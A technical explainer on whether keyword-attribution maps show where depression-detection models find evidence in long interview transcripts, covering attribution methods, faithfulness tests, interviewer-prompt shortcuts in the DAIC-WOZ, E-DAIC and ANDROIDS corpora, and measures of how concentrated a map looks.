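# Do keyword-attribution maps show where a model finds its evidence in a long conversation, and how can they be checked?

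## What a keyword map of a conversation claims

A keyword map shows where certain words appear in a conversation. These are the words that an explanation method credits with a computer model's output, which may be a label for the whole conversation, such as "depressed", or an answer to a question about it. Researchers draw these maps because the models are opaque and the conversations are long. The best-known examples come from depression interviews. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) found that keywords formed narrow bands in the interviewer's questions but were scattered in the participants' answers.

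A short invented interview shows how a keyword map is made. The interviewer asks, "How have you been sleeping?" and the participant answers, "Badly. I wake at four and lie there, and I'm *tired* all day." The interviewer asks, "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" and the participant says, "Yes, two years ago." The interviewer then asks, "Do you still go to *therapy* now?" and the participant replies, "Not since spring. I got *tired* of the drive." A model takes these 44 words as input and estimates a 0.81 probability that the participant is depressed. An explanation method picks out "tired" and "therapy" as keywords, which marks the three words in italics.

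| Keyword | Speaker | Position in the conversation | Share of that turn's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| tired | participant | 36% | 1 of 13 |
| therapy | interviewer | 77% | 1 of 7 |
| tired | participant | 93% | 1 of 9 |

The map shows this interview as one column, running from 0% at the start to 100% at the end, with a coloured patch at each of the three positions. Published maps put many columns side by side. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) does this for two sets of interviews. A band across the columns means that keywords recur at about the same point in many interviews.

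### Terms and measures

A transcript is the written record of a conversation, and a turn is what one speaker says before the other speaks. A classifier is a model that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers divide their labelled interviews into three parts. They fit the classifier on the training split, choose between versions of it on the development split, and keep the test split for a final measurement. DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of 189 interviews conducted by an animated character that a person controls, has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing.

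The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of people labelled "depressed" who are depressed) with recall (the share of depressed people whom the model finds): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each class, so it gives a low score to a classifier that ignores the smaller class. Burdisso and colleagues count 77 control participants and 30 depressed ones in the training split, so a classifier that labels everybody "control" is right 72% of the time. Its F1 is 0.84 for the control class and 0 for the depressed class, which gives a macro F1 of 0.42. The area under the curve (AUC), another common measure, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen control; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

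A model can score much higher on the development split than on the test split. Watawana and colleagues trained a network on the interviewer's turns alone and kept the version that did best on the development split. Its macro F1 was 0.88 on that split and 0.62 on the test split. A map of a model's keywords has the same problem, because the model may rely on patterns that do not hold up in new interviews. Even a high F1 or AUC does not show where in the conversation the evidence lay.

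### How words get their scores

An attribution score, or saliency score, is a number for how much a word, sentence or turn contributed to an output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of methods for producing these scores. The methods differ mainly in their definition of "contributed".

Some models produce the scores themselves. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights are already an explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the score of input i as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the weight times the difference between the input and its average. If "tired" has a weight of 0.4 and occurs twice in this interview but half a time in the average interview, its score is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The depression maps come from a more complex model, a graph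 network that treats words and interviews as points in one network and gives each point a probability of belonging to the depressed group. Burdisso and colleagues call a word a keyword when its probability for "depressed" exceeds its probability for "not depressed". With two classes, the threshold is one half, so a word at 0.51 gets the same mark as a word at 0.99.

Gradient methods suit neural networks, which turn each word into a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when those numbers shift very slightly. It can mislead where the output has levelled off, because a word that matters a great deal can still have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients, a popular remedy, starts from a baseline, such as a text of blank padding symbols, and moves in a straight line to the real text. It multiplies the average gradient along the way by the distance travelled,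 so the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. But the scores depend on which baseline is chosen, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input scores ½, while from the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1. Both calculations are correct, and the model and its output are the same in each.

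Attention weights can serve as keyword scores that the model already computes. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each word's representation is updated with a weighted mixture of other words, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. A model has many sets of these weights, known as heads, so whoever makes the map has to choose which to use. For instance, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses the most influential head in the last layer at the moment the model produces its answer. A large weight need not reflect meaning. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reviews earlier work on heads that attend to a fixed distance away, whatever word is there. It also describes an earlier method that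 multiplies attention weights by gradients. Researchers still dispute whether the weights explain anything. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace found that changing a classifier's attention often barely changed its predictions, while Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not rule out an explanatory role altogether.

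The most direct way to score a piece of text is to remove it and measure how the output changes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Leave-one-out hides one piece at a time and records the fall in the output. A LIME-like method hides many different combinations of pieces, fits a linear model to the results and uses its weights as the scores. Shapley methods average the change in the output when a piece is added to different sets of other pieces. An exact Shapley calculation needs every possible set, 2ᵈ of them for d pieces. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible beyond about 20 pieces, so in practice researchers sample the sets or consider only neighbouring text.

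Removing a word can also mislead, because it may leave a sentence no one would say, such as "Do you still go to now?" The model's response may then reflect the oddity of the text more than the importance of the missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection, and also objects that gradients measure the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if the word were gone. Unsurprisingly, methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A map is therefore hard to interpret if its method and baseline are not given.

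### One interview or the whole dataset

A local explanation covers one output, such as why this interview received 0.81. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as a list of words that the model has learned to associate with depression. The depression maps mix the two, because Burdisso and colleagues took one global list of keywords from each network and then plotted where those words fell in each interview. Only the positions are specific to an interview, although the column looks like an explanation of that individual case.

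A global list marks both uses of "tired", because the word is on the list. A local method could give a high score to "tired all day" and none to "tired of the drive", provided the model itself responds differently to the two phrases.

### Three claims a reader may take from the map

The invented map can be read as making three claims. The weakest, the occurrence claim, is that these words occur at these places. The dependence claim is stronger and says that the model's output depends on these words. The strongest, the clinical claim, is that the participant's language shows a sign of depression at those places.

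Anyone can check the occurrence claim with a text search, and it is true of all three marks. Suppose someone blanks out both uses of "tired", runs the model again, and still gets 0.81. The dependence claim has then failed for "tired", although the map still marks it. Chen and colleagues constructed a clear case of such misplaced credit. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. A version of Shapley values that follows correlations in the data still gave credit to body mass index.

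The clinical claim fails for "therapy". Suppose that blanking out the word lowers the model's output from 0.81 to 0.38. The model clearly depends on the word, but the interviewer said it, because the participant had just reported a diagnosis. Burdisso and colleagues describe the same mechanism in the real interviews, where a "yes" to certain questions led to specific follow-up questions that a model could learn to recognise. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what the model is supposed to measure. If interviewers elsewhere asked everyone the therapy question, it would not distinguish depressed participants from the rest. The map also leaves waking at four unmarked, although it is a familiar complaint in depression.

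A more accurate account of the model can be a worse guide to the facts about the condition. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 causal genes among 1,000, fitted a sparse linear model, and ranked the genes by two kinds of Shapley value. The ranking that gave credit only to genes the model used recovered fewer of the true causes than the ranking that spread credit over correlated genes. Which ranking to prefer depends on whether the question is about the model or about the world.

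### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. If the invented model relies on "therapy", an explanation that highlights "I wake at four and lie there" would seem plausible to a clinician but be unfaithful. Highlighting "therapy" would be faithful, though it might look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one.

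Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, tests of faithfulness examine what the output depends on. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes the input (agreement), and the changed inputs must be of a kind the model was trained to handle (validity). The most common tests delete the highlighted words, or everything except them, and measure how far the model's confidence falls. These tests check agreement but often don't establish validity. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against calling an explanation simply "faithful" or "unfaithful", since every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere. Faithfulness comes in degrees and may vary between tasks or between interviews.

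Faithfulness concerns only the claim that the model depends on the highlighted keywords. If the model relies on a shortcut, a perfectly faithful map will show that shortcut.

### Why a conversation is harder than a sentence

A removal test can miss evidence that is repeated. The same fact seldom appears twice in a single sentence, but it may well come up five times in an hour of talk. Suppose a model outputs 1 if "tired" occurs anywhere in a conversation and 0 otherwise, and the word occurs twice. Hiding either use alone changes nothing, because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. A Shapley calculation gives each ½.

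Speakers also contribute unequal amounts. Burdisso and colleagues report that in the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, the interviewer produces on average 567 tokens (words or fragments of words) and the participant 1,606. Across the whole training set, the interviewer uses 232 distinct words and the participants use 5,858. One keyword makes up 14% of the seven-word therapy question and 8% of the thirteen-word answer about sleep, so a plot of keyword density shows the question as stronger evidence even if the two keywords have the same score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that it is unclear whether words, phrases or sentences are the best units for readers, and that smaller units require more runs of the model. Adding up word scores within each turn favors long turns. Using only the highest score in each turn reduces this bias but discards evidence that builds up gradually.

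The hardest difficulty is that turns respond to one another. The map of the invented interview does not mark "Yes, two years ago", and deleting that answer might leave the output at 0.81. Yet without it the interviewer would not have asked about therapy. A deletion test leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged, so it cannot measure how an answer influenced later questions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that scores for text-generating models have no fixed meaning until we specify, among other things, which output they explain, what stays fixed and which parts of the input may receive credit. This applies strongly to a chat model, because its own earlier words are part of its input. In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, the words the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution for its next word and the question received 25%,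 so the raw map would mislead someone who wanted to know which part of the question mattered. The difficulty grows over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) points out that a method that scores all earlier turns in one pass (flat attribution) can credit a recent restatement and miss the turn where the information entered the conversation.

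## Keyword maps of depression interviews

The best-known keyword maps all come from one kind of graph network, trained on three corpora (collections of recorded interviews). In *Node-weighted Graph Convolutional Network for Depression Detection in Transcribed Clinical Interviews* (2023), Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues built the network to detect depression from the participant's words. In 2024, Burdisso and colleagues used it to compare the two speakers in the DAIC-WOZ corpus. In March 2026, Watawana and colleagues extended the comparison to the other two corpora, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS.

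### The three corpora

In DAIC-WOZ, a person in another room controls Ellie, an animated interviewer that speaks English. The sessions last 7 to 33 minutes and average 16, according to USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database*, the web page of the University of Southern California institute that collected them. The participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area.

Ellie has 191 prompts. Some are general questions, such as what the participant is like after too little sleep. Others are requests for more detail or reactions ("uh huh", "wow!", "i'm sorry"). The interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer covers planned topics but varies the follow-up questions. In the training split, Burdisso and colleagues count an average of 190 words per interview from Ellie (standard deviation 27) and 621 from the participant (standard deviation 326).

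The labels come from the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire on current depression. A score of 10 or more counts as depressed, according to the *DAIC-WOZ Dataset Schema*, a set of technical notes on the corpus. Someone who recovered from depression years ago can therefore be a control, and someone who has never been diagnosed can be in the depressed group.

E-DAIC is an extended version of DAIC-WOZ with the same character and questionnaire. It has 163 interviews for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. According to USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the manual for the corpus, software ran every session in the test split, while the other two splits mix automatic sessions with human-controlled ones. Watawana and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the interviewer as fully automatic. The automatic sessions have IDs from 600 to 718, so there are at most 119.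 The test split contains 56 of them, which leaves at most 63 among the other 219 sessions, so at least 156 of those had a human operator. The human-controlled sessions have IDs from 300 to 492, the same range as DAIC-WOZ. The two corpora therefore appear to share many interviews, and similar maps from both should not count as two independent findings.

ANDROIDS is a better independent check. It contains Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls, recorded on laptop microphones in mental-health centres. The controls match the depressed group in gender, age and education. Clinicians made the diagnoses, and the human interviewers were told to say as little as possible. Participants also read a short story aloud, but Watawana and colleagues used only the interviews.

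| Corpus | Interviewer | Depressed / control | Basis of label | Transcripts behind the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Ellie, run by a person | 42 / 100 (without the test split) | questionnaire | manual |
| E-DAIC | Ellie, run by a person or by software | 66 / 209 | questionnaire | automatic |
| ANDROIDS | human | 64 / 52 | clinical diagnosis | automatic |

The E-DAIC counts are those of the 2023 paper. Watawana and colleagues later corrected several labels that did not agree with the questionnaire scores.

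A map can only mark words that are in the transcript, so transcript quality matters. DAIC-WOZ includes manual transcripts of both speakers, E-DAIC has transcripts of only the participant, and ANDROIDS has none. Watawana and colleagues therefore transcribed both speakers in E-DAIC and ANDROIDS with WhisperX, a speech recognition program. They had timestamps for the participant's speech and treated the remaining audio as the interviewer's. For E-DAIC participants, WhisperX had a word error rate of 15.3% against the official transcripts. There is no equivalent figure for the interviewers because the official transcripts omit their speech.

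Transcription errors are easy to find in the published excerpts. In one E-DAIC interview, the transcript has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of a conversation about emotions. In another, it has her asking "Do you feel like they're possessive?", and the participant answers that yes, it's very useful. Ellie almost certainly asked whether therapy is useful. Speech recognition programs sometimes produce stock phrases when they process silence, which may explain the first example. If so, the interviewer's text may also contain traces of the participant's pauses.

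### How the network scores words and interviews

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In this network, every training interview and every word in the vocabulary is a node. Each edge has a weight, which Burdisso and colleagues calculate in three ways.

The weight of an edge between two words is their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose "therapy" occurs in 20% of text passages, "useful" in 10%, and both together in 8%. By chance, they would occur together in 2%, so the weight is the natural logarithm of 8/2, or about 1.39. If the result is zero or negative, the network has no edge between the words.

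An edge between an interview and a word has a tf-idf weight, which rises with the number of times the word occurs in that interview and falls with the number of interviews that contain it. In the simplest version of the formula, a word found in all 107 training interviews has a weight of zero, while each use of a word found in only 30 adds log(107/30), or about 1.27. Questions that Ellie asks everybody therefore contribute little compared with follow-up questions that only some participants hear.

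Each word also has an edge to itself, weighted by the word's PageRank, a score for a node's importance in the whole graph. Ordinary graph networks give all these edges the same weight. The main innovation of the 2023 paper was to weight them differently.

The calculation then has two rounds:

H = ReLU(Ã X W₀)

Z = softmax(Ã H W₁)

X holds each node's starting values. An interview starts with its tf-idf weights, and a word starts with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Ã holds the edge weights, scaled so that nodes with many strong edges do not dominate, and W₀ and W₁ hold the numbers that the network learns. In the first round, each node receives a weighted mixture of its neighbours' values, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each node then has 64 values. The second round mixes the neighbours' values again and reduces the result to two numbers, which softmax turns into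 probabilities of "depressed" and "control" that add up to 1.

During training, Burdisso and colleagues adjust W₀ and W₁ until the outputs for the training interviews fit their labels. The words have no labels and receive probabilities only because they go through the same two rounds as the interviews. This shared output space makes the maps possible.

A simplified example shows how an interview gets its probability of being classed as "depressed". Suppose that after the first round, "therapy" has a learned value of +2, "useful" +1 and "changes" −1, where positive values favour "depressed". If an interview's edge weights to these words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, its total is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.71. The second round is a weighted sum over words because, in the published definition, interviews have no edges to themselves or to one another.

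The keyword rule applies its threshold of 0.5 to the word's own output for "depressed", which also depends on the word's neighbours. If "changes" has an edge of 0.6 to "therapy" and an edge of 0.01 to itself, its total is 1.2 − 0.01 = 1.19, which gives a probability of 0.77. The map would then mark "changes" as evidence of depression even though it lowered the interview's output. Real self-links may well be this weak, because PageRank scores normally add up to 1 across all the nodes. The published maps don't show how often they mark a word that lowered the output.

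The final network has nodes for only some words. Burdisso and colleagues tried several vocabulary sizes and kept whichever did best on the development split. Their participant-only network in 2024 used 250 of the participants' 5,858 words, chosen because their use differed most between the depressed and control groups in a standard statistical test. For the interviewer-only network, they selected words by the weights that a simpler linear classifier had learned. Both lists therefore reflected the depression labels before the graph was built. The small vocabulary has the practical advantage of keeping the network small. A 250-word network has about 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 335 million in a large version of BERT, a language model that the 2023 paper used for comparison.

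### The DAIC-WOZ maps

Burdisso and colleagues plotted where each network's keywords occur in every interview, with depressed participants and controls shown separately. A white line divides the training interviews, which make up 107 of the 142 columns, from the development interviews. Some difference between the depressed and control groups is inevitable in the training interviews, because their labels helped to choose the keywords.

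In the interviewer-only maps, almost every depressed participant's column has coloured patches, mostly in a single segment after the interview's midpoint. This is generally where Ellie, the interviewer, turns to more personal questions about past mental-health problems. The control columns look clearly different. In the participant-only maps, the patches vary between interviews without a distinct pattern, and the two groups are harder to tell apart.

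Burdisso and colleagues conclude that the participant-only network uses evidence from the whole conversation, while the interviewer-only network relies mostly on a few specific questions. They also consider that the interviewer's keywords separate the groups better, which fits the interviewer-only network's slightly higher F1 (0.88 against 0.85 on the development split).

### Interview 381

An excerpt from interview 381, in the development split, shows the dialogue under one of the bands. Ellie asks whether the participant has been diagnosed with depression and how long ago. The participant replies that it was a long time ago, at about age ten. The participant had been missing a lot of school, and "they" arranged visits to a therapist, then a psychologist, then a psychiatrist. Ellie asks, "do you still go to therapy now", and the participant says the visits stopped in the teenage years. When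 Ellie asks "why did you stop", the participant answers that therapy didn't seem to help. Ellie later asks about disturbing thoughts, and the participant reports none.

According to Burdisso and colleagues, this passage contains the only four questions that the interviewer-only network used to classify the participant. The question about a diagnosis of depression is not among them. The researchers suggest that Ellie may ask many people that question, but that her follow-ups reveal when the answer was "yes".

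The same keyword list applies everywhere, so if the diagnosis question has no marks, none of its words can be on the list, not even "depression."

The network received only Ellie's side of the interview, but anyone reading it could reconstruct much of this history. "How long ago were you diagnosed" implies an earlier "yes", and "why did you stop" implies past therapy. The shortcut therefore contains real information about the participant that a clinician would also want to know. But the participant has just told the interviewer about the diagnosis, so a system that detects it from the follow-up questions adds nothing. It also provides little information about depressed people who have never sought help, for whom screening would be most useful.

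### The E-DAIC and ANDROIDS maps

Watawana and colleagues found the same contrast in the other two corpora. The interviewer-only maps have narrow, bright bands, while the participant-only maps have faint colour across most of the timeline.

In ANDROIDS, the recurring interviewer prompts are about the participant's family, how they spent the last week, and whether they work. One excerpt marks "della sua famiglia" ("about your family") in one question and "cosa" ("what") in another, so the keywords include ordinary grammatical words. The bands also fall at different times in different interviews. Watawana and colleagues infer that the network has learned a type of prompt. This is plausible, but they don't establish why such prompts go with depression. Interviewers who are supposed to say little may have to ask more questions when a participant gives short answers, but the maps can't be used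 to test this explanation against others.

How family keywords relate to depression also depends on the speaker and the corpus. In 2023, Burdisso and colleagues sorted the DAIC-WOZ participants' words into psychological categories and found that words about family were more typical of the control group. In the Italian interviews, by contrast, an interviewer's question about family counts towards a prediction of depression.

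For E-DAIC and DAIC-WOZ, Watawana and colleagues name three prompts that the network uses: "How do you cope with that?" and "Do you still go to therapy?", the latter followed by "Do you feel therapy is useful?" The network makes little use of other clinically relevant questions, including those about post-traumatic stress, symptoms, reasons for seeking help and the effects of therapy.

In the E-DAIC excerpts, Ellie asks a depressed participant whether they are still in therapy. The participant says yes, and Ellie asks whether it is useful. A control participant answers the same therapy question with "no absolutely not", and Ellie asks "why did you stop". Watawana and colleagues argue that this difference in follow-up questions is enough for the network to separate the two groups.

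That may be true on average, but it cannot be a simple rule, because the participant in interview 381 also heard "why did you stop", and Burdisso and colleagues present that interview as a case in which the follow-ups reveal depression. In the E-DAIC control excerpt, the transcript attributes "why did you stop" to the participant, although it is plainly Ellie's question. An interviewer-only network trained on this transcript would not receive the follow-up, and a participant-only network would receive part of Ellie's script. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that errors in transcription and speaker separation may affect their comparison. Such errors would make the two maps more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the difference between them.

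### What the maps support

There is a good case for the researchers' reading of the interviewer-only maps. A network trained only on Ellie's words cannot have used the participant's language, however high its score. The researchers used the maps to find particular questions, which suggested a mechanism that a score alone would not have revealed. Ellie's vocabulary is so small that a word such as "cope" or "therapy" points to very few prompts, which makes it reasonable to infer the questions from the keywords. The contrast also appears in ANDROIDS, which has a different language, human interviewers and clinical diagnoses. Burdisso and colleagues found further support by training a different kind of model on each half of the DAIC-WOZ interviews.

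The case that the participant-only network uses genuine signs of depression is weaker. Its main support is the 2023 analysis of psychological categories, which found that words about negative emotion and cognitive processes were more typical of the depressed group, while words about positive emotion and social life were more typical of controls. This agrees with earlier psychological research and makes the word list plausible as a whole, but many individual words could be there by chance. If none of the 5,858 words had any connection with depression, a test at the usual 5% level would pick out about 293 of them, more than the 250 the network uses. The network's macro F1 also fell from 0.85 on the development split to 0.59 on the test split, which means much of what it learned did not carry over to new people.

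The maps of both speakers have a more basic limit, because they show the positions of words but the network ignores word order. Burdisso and colleagues describe the network as "sequence-agnostic", and after training it receives an interview as a set of word counts. Shuffling all of Ellie's words in interview 381 would leave the output and the keywords exactly the same, but the keywords would be scattered over the whole column and the band would disappear.

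The band's position comes from the script. Ellie tends to ask about past mental-health problems after the midpoint, so words from those questions appear there. If the designers had put the same questions at the start, the same network could give the same outputs, with a band at the top of the map. "The model focuses on the second half" means that the model relies on words Ellie mostly says in the second half. Watawana and colleagues write that interviewer-only models exploit fixed prompts and positions, but the graph network can exploit only the prompts because it has no information about their positions. The ANDROIDS maps fit this description well, since their bands move with the questions.

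The blank areas are also easy to misread. With two classes, any word in the network's vocabulary that is not a keyword for "depressed" leans towards "control", apart from an exact tie. The map leaves these words blank, along with words that the researchers removed from the vocabulary before training, but only the removed words are certain to have had no effect. The map therefore does not support the claim that the network used just four questions in interview 381, because words elsewhere in the interview may have pulled the output towards "control". For the same reason, an empty control column does not explain why the network produced that label.

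The published training settings also suggest that some words may cross the threshold of one half only narrowly. Burdisso and colleagues report that their best networks trained for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of about 0.000001. They used AdamW, a training method in which each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. Even with a separate update for each of the 107 interviews, a weight could move by only about 0.001 over the ten passes. If these settings are reported correctly, the network would stay close to its random starting point, and a second training run might produce a different list of keywords. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper reports a second run.

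Both papers also trained Longformer, a transformer for long texts that does take account of word order. It could in principle learn that a question matters more at one point in an interview than at another. But the keyword rule depends on the graph network's shared output space, and neither paper includes a map for Longformer. The published maps therefore give no evidence on whether a model that can use position does so.

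## What makes a map look concentrated or diffuse

The interviewer says less than the participant and has a much smaller vocabulary, and the researchers chose the words for the interviewer-only and participant-only networks in different ways. Any of these differences can make a map look concentrated or diffuse, even if both networks use their evidence in the same way.

### Measures of concentration

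Suppose each of the N turns in a conversation has an attribution score of zero or more. Dividing a turn's score by the total gives its share, pᵢ. Four measures summarise how unequal the shares are:

- The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares.
- Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 when one turn holds everything and ln N when all turns are equal.
- The effective number of turns is exp(H), the number of equally scored turns that would have the same entropy.
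- The Gini coefficient is G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (N − k + ½)/N, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest. It is 0 when all turns are equal and close to 1 when one turn holds everything.

| Scores in a 30-turn conversation | Top-4 share | Entropy | Effective number of turns | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns equal, 26 at zero | 100% | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| 30 turns equal | 13% | 3.40 | 30.0 | 0.00 |
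| 1 turn at 2.0, 29 at 0.01 | 89% | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.84 |

The measures sometimes rank conversations differently. The conversation with one dominant turn is the most concentrated by effective number, but the one with four equal turns is more concentrated than it by both the Gini coefficient and the top-4 share.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. Two of the criteria matter a great deal for conversations: adding items with a score of zero must raise the measure, and duplicating the whole set must leave it unchanged. Four equal turns therefore have a Gini coefficient of 0.87 in a 30-turn conversation and 0.93 in a 60-turn one, if all the other turns score zero. This means that adding zero-scoring turns, such as an interviewer's "uh huh", makes the map more concentrated by this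 measure. The effective number of turns is 4 in both conversations. It better measures how many turns a reader would need to inspect, while the Gini coefficient is closer to a measure of what fraction of the conversation they make up.

When only one score is above zero, the formula for the Gini coefficient gives 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of turns, not exactly 1 as *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) states. The value is 0.97 for 30 turns but only 0.75 for four, so very short conversations need some care.

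Entropy also depends on length, because a longer text has more places for the scores to go. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides entropy by its maximum, ln N, to compare models that write out their reasoning at different lengths, and describes this as a partial correction. It can overcorrect. When the attribution is split equally among four turns, the result is 0.41 in a 30-turn conversation and 0.24 in a 300-turn one. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) instead repeats its analysis on only the first 512 tokens of each response. The equivalent for interviews would be to compare stretches with the same number of turns.

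None of these measures depends on order. Four marked turns in a row get the same values as four scattered across an hour, although only the first pattern looks like a band. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also found that groups of tokens differed reliably in how many positions they attended to, but much less reliably in how far apart those positions were. Span therefore needs its own measure, such as the length of the shortest stretch of conversation that holds 80% of the total score.

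A band across many interviews also requires the evidence to fall at a similar point in each column. If every interview had all its evidence in a single turn, but that turn came at a different point each time, the full map would look diffuse even though each column was as concentrated as possible.

The method of converting scores to shares also affects how concentrated a map looks. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies components inside language models, calculates entropy after applying softmax to the scores. If two turns have scores of 0.10 and 0.01, dividing each score by the total gives shares of 91% and 9%, for an effective number of 1.4. Softmax at its default setting gives 52% and 48%, for an effective number of 2.0. Maps also differ in how they treat negative scores. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses absolute values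 in its maps of images, so evidence against a label counts as much as evidence for it. The depression maps show only the words that favour "depressed".

### Equal marks and unequal weights

A map that marks every keyword alike can badly misrepresent how a model works. Suppose a model finds 30 keywords in an interview, each in a different turn. One has a weight of 2.0 and the other 29 have a weight of 0.01 each, so the strongest keyword carries 87% of the total weight of 2.29. If the map marks all 30 equally, its effective number of turns is 30 and it looks diffuse. Marking them by weight reduces the effective number to 2.2.

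The depression maps use equal marks, so they can't show which of these situations applies. A weighted map could be made from the graph network, because each word adds its own term (edge weight times learned value) to an interview's output before softmax. Plotting those terms would show how much each word raised or lowered the output for that interview, and would remove the marks on words that lowered it.

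Thresholds create a similar problem, because the cutoff partly determines how many words are marked. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports the share of words whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value. If the scores are positive and add up to 1, at most ten words can reach that threshold, however long the text is. Ten words are about 5% of Ellie's average 190 words but 1.6% of a participant's 621, so the map of the longer text will tend to look more selective.

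*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) instead marks a segment if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of segments. This threshold adapts to length, but if any score is positive, at least one segment passes, even if the model hardly used the text. If all segments have equal scores, they all pass.

Tang and colleagues measured how much such a rule can matter, using a program that traces which earlier turns a statement depends on. They compared the program's links between turns with a reference set for 190 statements. When the program kept only the highest-scoring turn at each step, the F1 for the links was 0.729. When it always kept the top three, F1 fell to 0.490 because many of the extra links were wrong. F1 was about 0.736 when the program first dropped turns that scored below 85% of the highest score, then kept up to three of the rest. If a map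 always shows three sources, that number may therefore be due more to the setting than to the model.

### From word scores to turn scores

Most methods score words or tokens, but readers usually want to know about turns, and the ranking of turns can depend on how the word scores are combined. Suppose a participant gives a 100-word answer in which every word scores 0.01, and a 5-word answer in which every word scores 0.1. The long answer ranks higher by sum (1.0 to 0.5), but the short answer ranks higher by mean or maximum (0.1 to 0.01).

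Discarding negative scores gives long turns a further advantage. One method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adds up only the positive word scores in each segment. Under this rule, a 100-word answer with 50 words at +0.01 and 50 at −0.01 scores 0.5, the same as the short answer, while a plain sum would give it 0. If the small scores are mostly noise, a talkative participant will seem to supply evidence in every long answer.

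Some methods combine these rules. With averaged attention, Tang and colleagues add up the attention within each sentence, then give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. This limits the advantage of long turns but still favours long sentences.

Burdisso and colleagues colour each turn in their excerpt from interview 381 by the proportion of its words that are keywords. One keyword therefore has a larger effect on the colour of a short turn, such as one of Ellie's questions, than on that of a long one. One keyword in "why did you stop" makes up 25% of the turn, and a 50-word reply would need 13 keywords to be coloured as strongly.

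### Vocabulary, frequency and the timeline

Vocabulary size affects the maps even more. Across the 107 DAIC-WOZ training interviews, Ellie uses 232 distinct words, each about 88 times on average, while the participants use 5,858, each about 11 times on average. The counts vary widely, since words such as "you" and "the" are far more common than most.

A word that occurs 11 times can appear in at most 11 of the 107 columns. Even if participants always said it at the same point, it could form a band across the map only if many other keywords lined up with it. A typical word of Ellie's can appear in most of the columns, and it tends to come at the same place each time because her lines are scripted. Some of the contrast between the two maps would therefore appear even if the networks had learned nothing about depression.

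The word lists add to this difference. The participant-only network's 250 words are about 4% of the participants' vocabulary. The interviewer-only network's list came from a different, automatic rule, and the 2024 paper doesn't give its length. In the 2023 paper, one participant list has 1,952 words, a third of the participants' vocabulary. That matches none of the fixed sizes the researchers tried, so it must have come from the automatic rule. The same fraction of Ellie's vocabulary would be about 77 words, whereas a list of 250 would have included every word she says.

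The best word list can also depend on which data split is used to choose it. On the E-DAIC participants' words, Burdisso and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network with all 7,991 words had a macro F1 of 0.80 on the development split and 0.72 on the test split. With 250 words, the scores were 0.64 and 0.84. A map from the full network could mark any of the 7,991 words, while a map from the smaller network could mark at most 250. Watawana and colleagues chose each network's vocabulary by its development score, so the density of their maps depends partly on that choice.

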